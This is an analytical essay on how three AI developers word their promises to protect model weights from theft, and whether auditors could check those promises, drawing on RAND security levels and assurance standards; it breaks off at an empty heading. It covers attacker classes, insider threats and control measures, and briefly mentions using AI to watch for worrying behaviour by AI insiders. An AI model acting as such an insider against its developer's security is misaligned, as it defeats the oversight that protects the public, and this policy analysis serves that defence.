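# How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their commitments to protect model weights, and whether the commitments can be checked

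## Model weights, the attackers who want them, and the frameworks that promise protection

The AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a policy on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In each policy, the company promises to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft once the model passes a stated level of dangerous ability. The companies word these promises very differently, and an outsider checking whether a company has kept its promise has to start with the wording.

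### Model weights and why theft is final

Training a large language model means gradually adjusting numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and suitable computers can run the model.

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, which compares the two costs using models that are now old. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the finished weights pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is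 a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, but companies find that harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

A thief who copies the weights can also avoid most of the developer's safeguards against harm. Some of these safeguards run outside the model. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic (2026) described plans for classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time), slower monitoring afterwards, and checks on who gets special access. None of these apply when a thief runs the model on other machines. Developers also build safeguards into the weights by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can, with some work, retrain the copy until it stops refusing. Access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", according to Google DeepMind's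 *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

The developer also cannot get the weights back. It can ban a customer or withdraw a model from its own service, but neither step affects a file on somebody else's disk, and whoever holds that file can keep copying it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Protection therefore has to be in place before the attack, so the timing of a company's promise matters as much as its strength.

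Weights are among the easier secrets for an AI company to guard. Nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers the way an engineer can memorize an architecture, and a company can keep the file on a few machines and watch for large transfers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), draws the same contrast between weights and research know-how, which spreads through code, documents and conversation. A promise to protect weights therefore concerns a definite object in known places, which ought to make it easier to examine than most promises.

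### Safety frameworks as if-then promises

Companies give the policies that contain these promises different names, but the general term is usually "safety framework". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first such policy into effect that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025, and eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of weights.

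The central promise in a framework of this kind is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will apply a certain protection. The dangerous ability is called the capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version that METR quoted, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it had to have the protection that Anthropic called the ASL-3 Security Standard. This arrangement spares a company from paying for heavy security around a model that could do little harm if stolen. It also adds a way for the promise to fail. Besides failing to apply the protection, a company may fail to notice (or to admit) that the model has crossed the threshold.

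One of OpenAI's if-then commitments took effect in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

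The three frameworks are these:

- Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The ASL-3 Security Standard belonged to the version of October 2024 and its revisions. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that text with what it called a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, and it had amended the new text three times by the end of May.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and since 2025 the company has attached a recommended level of security to them.
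- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". By August the company was rewriting that foundation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

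### RAND's attackers and security levels

A promise of "strong security" means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop, since defenses that stop a hobbyist can fail against an intelligence service. RAND published a report in 2024 to give companies and governments a common scale for comparing security against different attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and specialists from national security agencies. They listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources.

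RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

| Level | Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
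| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access | A well-known criminal hacking group; a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A foreign intelligence agency |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | One of the few operations that a leading state most wants to succeed |

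The steps between classes are very uneven, with the budget rising a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a strong criminal group counts as OC2 when it scatters untargeted attacks and as OC3 when it works patiently on one company.

The scale may also be out of date. RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do at the time. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will strengthen attackers with few resources. If $10,000 now buys a more skilful attack than it did in 2024, the measures RAND then thought sufficient against OC2 may no longer be enough.

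That possibility depends on a distinction that is easy to lose when people use "SL3" as shorthand. Each level has a goal, which says whom the system should stop. SL3's goal is a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Each level also has a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that RAND's researchers estimated to be the minimum for reaching the goal. The SL3 benchmark includes everything from the two levels below. It adds, among much else, approval by more than one person for sensitive access to the weights, software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely, a programme to detect insiders, tests by an elite outside team, and two independent layers of security. (SL4 calls for four such layers and SL5 for eight.)

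A company can meet the benchmark without reaching the goal, because many of the 38 routes are independent of one another. Excellent protection against hacking, for example, does not protect a forgotten second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. A company can also reach the goal by means that are not on the list. The experts disagreed about how well the lists match the goals. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and were far apart on the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would already hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

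RAND's researchers wrote that their 2024 benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the caution two years later for their own lists. A separate RAND study of how governments enforce security rules in fields such as nuclear power and health care found that a working regime needs four elements: capable institutions to lead it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. The benchmarks provide only a draft of the security requirements. Others have begun to build on them, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into a standard for data centres.

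A company that cites a RAND level in its promise, as Google DeepMind does, might mean the goal or the list. An inspector could check the list item by item, but assessing the goal would require estimating how a hypothetical attack would turn out.

### Insiders

An insider is an employee or contractor who could steal weights or help someone else steal them. Insiders are hard to place on a scale based on money and manpower. One researcher with a grievance has no hacking infrastructure and almost no budget, but may already hold the permissions that an outside group would spend months trying to get. RAND put insiders in OC3 with the crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the defenses needed only partly overlap.

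SL2 is therefore not meant to stop insiders. RAND noted this and added that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Outsiders can also recruit them. RAND estimated that an OC2 attacker who tried bribery at an ordinary technology company would have at most a 20 percent chance of getting closer to the weights, while the most capable OC3 attackers would have a 60 to 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded expert opinions, not measured frequencies. Still, the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger, though they disagreed about much else in the field of human intelligence.

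They disagreed about how far a company should go in response. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Since measures against insiders restrict a company's own staff and slow its research, a promise to stop insiders burdens the company more than a promise to stop outsiders. The frameworks therefore differ in how they treat insiders. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind's Security level 2+, introduced in April 2026, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left out certain kinds of insider.

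### Promising an outcome and promising a measure

RAND's split between goals and benchmarks reappears in the sentences that companies write. A company can promise an outcome: thieves of a certain kind will fail. Or it can promise a measure: two people must approve any access to the weights. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 contained a good example of the second sort. The company intended to require approval from more than one party, to end standing high-level access to the weights, and to grant temporary access only after a staff member had given a reason and confirmed the request with a hardware device. (It described these plans as non-binding.)

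The public cares about whether weights are stolen, but theft is very hard to observe. A year without a known theft is weak evidence of good security since, as RAND pointed out, the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years. A known theft need not show that a company's security was worse than it had said, either. RAND's goals describe systems that "likely" thwart "most" attempts, and a system can meet that description and still be breached. Suppose a company's defences stop 95 percent of attacks of a given class, and each attack is independent of the others. After twenty attacks, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

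A commitment to a specific security measure can be checked with more ordinary evidence. If two people must approve every access, an inspector can search the access records for an occasion when one person got in alone, and a single case is enough to show that the company broke its commitment. But the company may keep the commitment and still have its weights stolen. Two colluding employees can satisfy a two-person rule, and the rule doesn't protect against a flaw in the software that enforces it. Fixed lists of measures also become outdated. RAND's researchers warned that a company could follow a flexible framework's instructions and still be insecure, and that a prescriptive framework could draw its attention from its real weaknesses to the items on the list.

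Companies have another reason to say little publicly about their security measures, because attackers read the frameworks too. When Anthropic published its plans, it said it had kept the description general to avoid giving away its defences. That concern is reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to withhold the details of a control than to withhold the fact that the control exists.

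## How to tell whether a clause can be checked

Accountants have long had to decide which claims an outsider can verify. Besides auditing accounts, they report on matters such as a company's sustainability record, regulatory compliance or computer security. They call this work assurance, and its rules apply well to promises about model weights.

### What an auditor needs before giving an opinion

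The main international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). American accountants work under attestation standards from their professional body, the AICPA. It based several of them on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*.

An auditor in this kind of work compares some state of affairs with criteria, meaning the benchmarks for judging it. A company's own promise can serve as the criterion, but only if it is "suitable". Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five characteristics:

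- Relevance: the results help the report's readers make decisions.
- Completeness: the results leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A rule that covered the weights in the main data centre but ignored the backup copies would fail here.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the results are free from bias. A company that promises only the measures it already has in place puts this in doubt.
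- Understandability: the readers can understand the results.

The AICPA has four attributes (relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness) that cover much the same ground.

The IAASB illustrates why an auditor needs criteria with the question of whether a company's customers are satisfied. One evaluator might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases within three months. The same company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the auditor and the readers need to know which one applies. Otherwise, each reader may interpret "satisfied" differently.

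The profession therefore treats unsuitable criteria as a reason to refuse the work. An auditor who finds the problem at the outset must raise it with the client. If the client cannot fix it, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor who finds the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must give a qualified conclusion (one with a stated reservation), an adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer (a refusal to conclude anything). ISAE 3000 also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria.

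The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older text that the US audit regulator retains, bars auditors from doing even a limited review when competent people using the same criteria would not reach materially similar results. A similar test can be applied to safety frameworks, where a clause is checkable if two competent, independent people with the same access would reach the same yes-or-no finding. The PCAOB text accepts that practitioners will sometimes differ because evaluation takes judgment, so a clause can still be checkable if people disagree in a few hard cases, but not if they disagree routinely.

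### The parts of a clause

A reader can apply the test by asking eight questions about a clause. Who has the duty? How strongly does the wording bind them? When does the duty apply? Which attackers should the protection stop? What must the company do or achieve? How is that measured? Who judges whether the company has done it? What evidence would settle whether it has?

Companies often leave the first question open by writing in the passive. "Access is restricted" could bind only the developer, or also the contractor who maintains the servers and the cloud company that owns them. A developer's policy does not by itself bind the other two, so an inspector would also need to see their contracts.

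How strongly a clause binds depends on its verb. A company that says it "will" do something breaks its word by not doing it. "We expect to" is a forecast, so a company that does otherwise has made a wrong forecast but has not broken a promise. "We recommend" gives advice, perhaps to the whole industry, which the company has not promised to follow itself. "May" allows an action without requiring it, so no conduct can breach it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, give an example from Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. They suggest naming the conditions that would trigger the consultation. In accounting, the IAASB avoids the problem by wording every requirement with "shall" and treating its explanatory guidance as imposing no requirement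 of its own.

A clause that relies on someone's judgment is easy to confuse with one that sets a standard. "Two people" is a standard that anybody can apply, whereas "measures that the head of security considers sufficient" depends on that person's opinion. An inspector can find out whether the head of security formed that opinion, but the clause gives no way to tell whether it was right.

### Kinds of clause

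Most clauses about weights fall into one of six kinds, and each kind needs a different check.

- A control clause names a measure to be in place, such as approval by two people. The inspector looks for the measure, and for occasions when it failed.
- A process clause requires a step, such as writing a report or consulting an outside expert, whatever the result. The inspector looks for proof that the step took place.
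- A reference to an outside standard borrows its content from somebody else's document, such as RAND's security levels. The clause can be no clearer than that document, and the company has to say which part of it (for RAND, the goal or the list of measures) it means to meet.
- An adequacy clause is met when someone judges protection to be good enough.
- An exclusion puts a class of attacker outside what the commitment must stop. A company cannot keep or break an exclusion, which only shrinks the duties around it. What matters is whether its edge is clear enough to place a particular thief on one side or the other.
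- An exception clause lets the developer apply less than the stated protection under some condition. The check then moves to the condition: did it hold, and who decided that it did?

A sentence can contain more than one kind of clause. For example, "Two people approve every export, and access is otherwise suitably limited" joins a control clause to an adequacy clause. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can report on only the part that has suitable criteria, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. A reader of a safety framework can likewise split the sentence and grade each half.

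Grading clause by clause also avoids the harder judgment of whether an organisation has complied overall. In another of the IAASB's examples, an organisation has complied with nine provisions of a law but not with one other. Whether it complied with the law as a whole depends on how much that provision matters, and competent auditors could disagree about that even if they agreed on all ten findings.

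### Three grades

The grades depend on the access that a finding would take.

Some clauses can be checked using public material. If a company promises to publish a summary of its security measures within 30 days of releasing a model, anyone who knows the release date can check the company's website to see whether it did. Clauses in this grade mostly concern publication, because outsiders can rarely see inside a company's security system.

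Other clauses can be checked only with inside access, and the depth of access needed varies a good deal. Homewood and colleagues list the sources a reviewer might use and rate how confidential each is. They rate organisation charts and process documents low, approval emails and request tickets medium, and system logs and tests of the live infrastructure high. An inspector can therefore establish that a company has an approval procedure without seeing anything very sensitive, but needs far more access to establish that nobody bypassed it. Access also helps only if the evidence still exists. The IAASB warns that evidence may be missing because of an organisation's document retention policy or inadequate information systems. A company that deletes its access logs after a month, for example, can prove little about the previous year.

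A published audit opinion can give outsiders good reason to believe the finding, but it does not move a clause from this grade to the public one, because outsiders are still relying on the auditor's access.

The remaining clauses cannot be checked as worded. A clause belongs in this group if two competent inspectors, given every log, document and interview they ask for, could still disagree about whether the company complied without either having made a mistake. More access would not resolve the disagreement, because the wording causes it. Homewood and colleagues point out that a reviewer of such a commitment may have to report that compliance cannot be determined. They also describe a worse alternative, in which the review becomes a box-ticking exercise because the wording is so vague that a wide range of conduct would satisfy it.

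### Two invented clauses

Here are two made-up clauses, both of which could pass for lines from a corporate security policy.

| Part | "Every export of weights needs approval by two named people and is logged" | "Weights are appropriately protected" |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Not stated; presumably the company and everyone working for it | Not stated |
| How strongly | "Needs" makes it a requirement | A flat statement in the present tense, with no hedge |
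| When | At every export, however capable the model | Always, on a plain reading |
| Against whom | Nobody named; in practice, one person acting alone | Nobody named |
| What to do or achieve | Obtain two approvals and make a log entry | Keep the weights in a protected state |
| By what measure | A count: two people, every export | "Appropriately" |
| On whose judgment | Hardly anyone's, once "export" has a definition | Not stated, so the company's by default |
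| With what evidence | The approvals and the log | None named |

The export clause is a control clause, but the word "export" is vague. It surely covers a copy sent to a customer, but it may not cover a copy sent to the company's second data centre, a compressed version of the model, or a transfer to the cloud provider that will run it. "Two named people" could mean two people from a fixed list or any two whose names end up in the record. These gaps are small, and a one-sentence definition would close each of them. Someone with inside access could then check the clause.

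An inspector can check the log for two approvals beside each entry, but this will not uncover an export that nobody logged. Finding one requires a second record made independently of the first, such as the network's own count of data leaving the machines that store the weights. Sampling can also miss faults. If one export in a hundred lacked its second approval, an inspector who drew 100 at random from a very large number would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no fault. A program that reads every entry avoids this problem. Auditors accept some risk of missing faults. The higher of the two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000 is called "reasonable", and the IAASB gives selective testing as one reason it is not absolute.

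"Weights are appropriately protected" is an adequacy clause, and it fails the thought experiment. Suppose one inspector takes "appropriately" to mean RAND's SL2, and the other takes it to mean SL3, which should also stop crime syndicates and insiders. They could examine the same machines and logs and disagree about whether the commitment was kept, and nothing in the clause would settle the disagreement.

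The company could fix the clause by turning it into a list of controls. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer or company can break a broad objective into controls that are each either met or not. In their mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case (the written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, and the controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of likely threats. For weights, the list might include the two-person rule for exports. But if the company keeps its list private, a reviewer who confirms every item has checked only the list, and the published clause is as vague as before.

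The company would not repair the clause by writing instead that its head of security will certify every quarter that the weights are appropriately protected. An inspector could easily check whether each certificate exists, but the company would have replaced an adequacy clause with a process clause without saying what "appropriately" means.

### Why a clear promise can be weak and a strong one unclear

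A company can follow the export clause perfectly and still lose its weights, as with any two-person rule. The clause does not even require anyone to read the log. Clauses in the public grade can protect weights even less. For example, a promise to publish an annual web page about weight security is very easy to check but does not prevent theft.

Commercial security audits have the same limitation. Many technology companies obtain a SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines their controls using the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Under many of those criteria, controls must be good enough "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination the objectives come largely from the company's own commitments to its customers. The less a company has committed to, the more easily it can get a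 clean report. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives no opinion on whether the controls worked in operation. A type 2 report includes that opinion for a stated period, along with the tests behind it, so only a type 2 report could support a finding about "every export".

Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough for the risk. Whether a clause can be checked is a question about compliance. But an auditor could not ignore adequacy altogether, because under ISAE 3000, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its readers. A signed finding that a company had complied with its export clause would mislead readers who took it to mean that the weights were safe.

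A third invented clause is "No intelligence service will be able to steal our weights." In 2024, RAND thought no company could achieve this. A theft that became public would prove the promise broken, but no inspector could confirm that the company had kept it, because a theft can stay hidden for years. The clause is therefore not checkable as worded. A promise to implement every measure on RAND's SL4 list would be less ambitious, but an inspector with inside access could check it.

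## Finding the text in force and how strongly it binds

A clause quoted in a news story may come from a policy that the company has since replaced. Anthropic put five texts into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anyone checking a promise therefore needs the version that applied on the day in question, and must then work out whether its words bind the company or only describe what it hopes to do.

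Anthropic makes it fairly easy to find the text in force. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, to log the changes, and to keep the current text on its website, and anyone can check whether it does. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. In a November 12 newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) still linked to it as the company's policy and found no entry on the policy page later than August.

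### From a required standard to a company plan

Anthropic's own changelog gives the history:

| Version | In force from | What changed for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with lists of required controls |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The ASL-3 standard sets overall requirements in place of detailed safeguards, and names the attackers it covers |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Clarifies which thresholds call for more than ASL-3 |
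| 2.2 | May 2025 | Leaves more kinds of insider outside the standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrite; separates company plans from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Revises thresholds and outside review; no logged change to weight protection |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research and the rules on risk reporting; again no logged change to weight protection |

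Until February 2026, Anthropic required models that reached certain thresholds to have the protection of the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept those words. The commitment implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide the required protection.

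Even then, the standard was not a fixed list of controls, since Anthropic had already made its requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" in October 2024. But it was published and had its own criteria, which an inspector could at least have started from.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a three-column table, which version 3.4 keeps. The left column lists dangerous capabilities. The middle column gives Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. The right column gives its recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

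Both columns, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, cover weight security, but at different strengths. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. For models that could do the work of the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind, or dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That level is meant to stop a standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency. Anthropic's own plans for these models do not include SL4.

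The difference began to matter in practice in November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by its overall progress and what it expects of future models. Under version 3.4, that finding calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and published reports on both, but it does not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4.

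The old policy would have treated a similar finding differently. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, recalls in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that people generally understood the old text to require protection against state-backed thieves at its highest research threshold. Version 3.0 took its single research threshold from the way Anthropic had measured that one, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. (Anthropic has since reworded the threshold twice.)

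The recommendations can still become duties in some circumstances. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the recommendations, and will delay development as needed. It makes a related promise for when all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case has arisen, and an outside inspector would usually have even less.

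### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic added that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that cannot demonstrate danger will struggle to persuade governments or competitors to act, and Anthropic thought politics had in any case shifted towards competitiveness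 and growth.

On weight security, the announcement quoted RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. This is weaker support for the change than it seems, because the level Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4. Karnofsky's argument is more direct. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he sees no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He thinks Anthropic should not do this alone. His argument therefore depends on whether a pause by one company would do any good, and someone who thinks it would has little reason to accept the weaker promise.

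Karnofsky also thinks the old standard distorted Anthropic's security work. It prompted a concerted effort, but much of that effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He worries that the company neglected routine improvements as a result. RAND's researchers had warned that prescriptive frameworks could have this effect.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably because they would rather a company admit its constraints than keep commitments it will not follow. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. It reversed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or it has a clear lead.

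Others doubt that either version is a commitment. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky points out in his post that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he thinks a policy can still push a company to act because falling short of its own public standard would be embarrassing.

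The reader's objection applies to any voluntary policy, including Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's. It has less force when the question is whether a company kept a past commitment. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The evaluations were still late under the old policy, whose deadline was clear enough to show it.

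### Maintain or improve on what?

Anthropic's current clause on protecting model weights opens with a firm commitment: "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". For safeguards against misuse, the classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for this purpose. For security, Anthropic mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls". It adds that "specifics may change", but that the measures will remain equally or more robust.

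In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its company column summarizes commitments found elsewhere and adds no separate plans, which makes the "will" less certain. The closest equivalents elsewhere are worded less firmly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) writes that it plans to maintain or improve the protections, though it also says it "can and will maintain the rigor" of them. In its rules for Risk Reports (regular published assessments of its models' risks), it promises either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to report noteworthy changes, so it could weaken a control and still comply by disclosing the change.

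An inspector would also need a baseline, and several documents could supply one. The words "ASL-3 protections" link to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the May 2025 announcement in which the company first applied the standard. Anthropic's longer report on the same step reprints the standard in an appendix. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a section on weight security. Anthropic also promises protections "at least as rigorous as those we have in place today" in the Roadmap, under a heading dated February 22, 2026.

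The choice of baseline could decide the finding. If Anthropic had added a control in November 2025 and dropped it in August 2026 without replacing it, its protection would be weaker than in February 2026 but no weaker than in May 2025. On a third possible reading, every improvement raises the required minimum, so dropping even a control added in June 2026 would be a breach.

It also matters whether the baseline is the old standard or the controls Anthropic built to meet it. Karnofsky reports that people were confused about what the standard demanded. Some thought it should stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had a lower bar in mind. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower bar even without its limits on outgoing data. If so, it could remove those limits and still meet that bar, but the weights would be less well protected.

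Even with an agreed baseline, two competent inspectors with full access could disagree about whether security was equally robust if Anthropic replaced a two-person approval rule with software that made the weights harder to copy. The security half of the clause therefore can't be checked as worded, except in extreme cases such as dropping most of the controls without replacing them.

Anthropic could improve the clause without making its defences public. It could give an outside reviewer a dated list of controls and promise not to remove any until the reviewer agreed that its replacement was at least as strong. The reviewer might judge badly, but an inspector could check whether a control had been removed and whether the reviewer had agreed.

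### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3 obliges Anthropic to maintain a Roadmap, publish it with redactions, and report whether it achieves the Roadmap's goals. The goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic calls them public goals against which it will grade its progress, and it can change them. It promises only to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious because it cannot achieve that goal.

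As of October 19, 2026, two of the goals directly concern weight security. The broader one, "Leveling up across the board", has a target date of July 1, 2027. Anthropic reasons that security depends on the weakest link, so it has listed key improvements and aims to achieve "a strong majority of them". From that phrase alone, a reader can't tell whether 13 out of 20 would be enough. In the October update, the company added goals on the physical security of data centres and on platform security, because it is building more data centres of its own.

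The other goal is to move towards an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants to keep complete, central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Almost any progress would meet the goal of moving towards this state. Whether the company has complete central records is more definite, but checking would require inside access.

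Anthropic redacts the public Roadmap partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which can choose some of the directors) receive the full text, so they can compare a redacted goal with the outcome. Everyone else has to rely on the company's summary.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves each wording of a security goal that has already ended. In February 2026, the company gave itself until April 1 to launch "moonshot" projects on extreme security. On April 2, it announced that it had started two. In one, it would explore a small prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. It set a May 15 deadline for the first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

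Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30, saying it wanted to put the resources into the levelling-up goal. In October, it marked the moonshot goal as completed on September 30. It wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project and built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, but had not focused on the physical controls.

Outsiders can reconstruct this sequence because Anthropic dates its changes and keeps the old texts. They can see that the deadline slipped and that the company postponed part of the original idea. But Anthropic itself decided that "broadly" was enough to count as completion. Williams and Freund object that the whole system works this way, with Anthropic setting the goals, judging its own progress and choosing what to redact.

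### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. The version matters when quoting the framework, because Security level 2+ first appeared in 3.1.

Google DeepMind ties security levels to its capability thresholds, but it calls the levels "recommended" and addresses them to the whole field. If it recommended SL3 for some capability and an inspector found that its own security reached only SL2, it would have ignored its own advice but, given the word "recommended", would not have broken a promise. Anthropic also makes recommendations to the industry, but it lists its own plans in a separate column. A reader has to look elsewhere for a sentence in which Google DeepMind accepts the recommended level as its own duty.

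### OpenAI's appendix and its second framework

OpenAI published a first, "beta" Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 introduces its security practices with "we will require", which sounds as binding as anything in the three companies' current texts. But the practices are in an appendix whose title describes the contents as "Illustrative".

Readers who give more weight to the verb would treat each practice as a requirement, so omitting one would be a breach. Those who give more weight to the title would treat the practices as examples of what OpenAI might require, and would accept a different set that did the same job. Two inspectors could therefore agree that a practice was missing but disagree about whether OpenAI had broken its commitment. OpenAI could resolve this by stating in one sentence whether the list is mandatory.

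OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a companion document from May 2026, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as "the foundation". That suggests looking first in the Preparedness Framework for the company's promise on weights, though the word "foundation" doesn't establish which document prevails if the two conflict.

### The words of obligation compared

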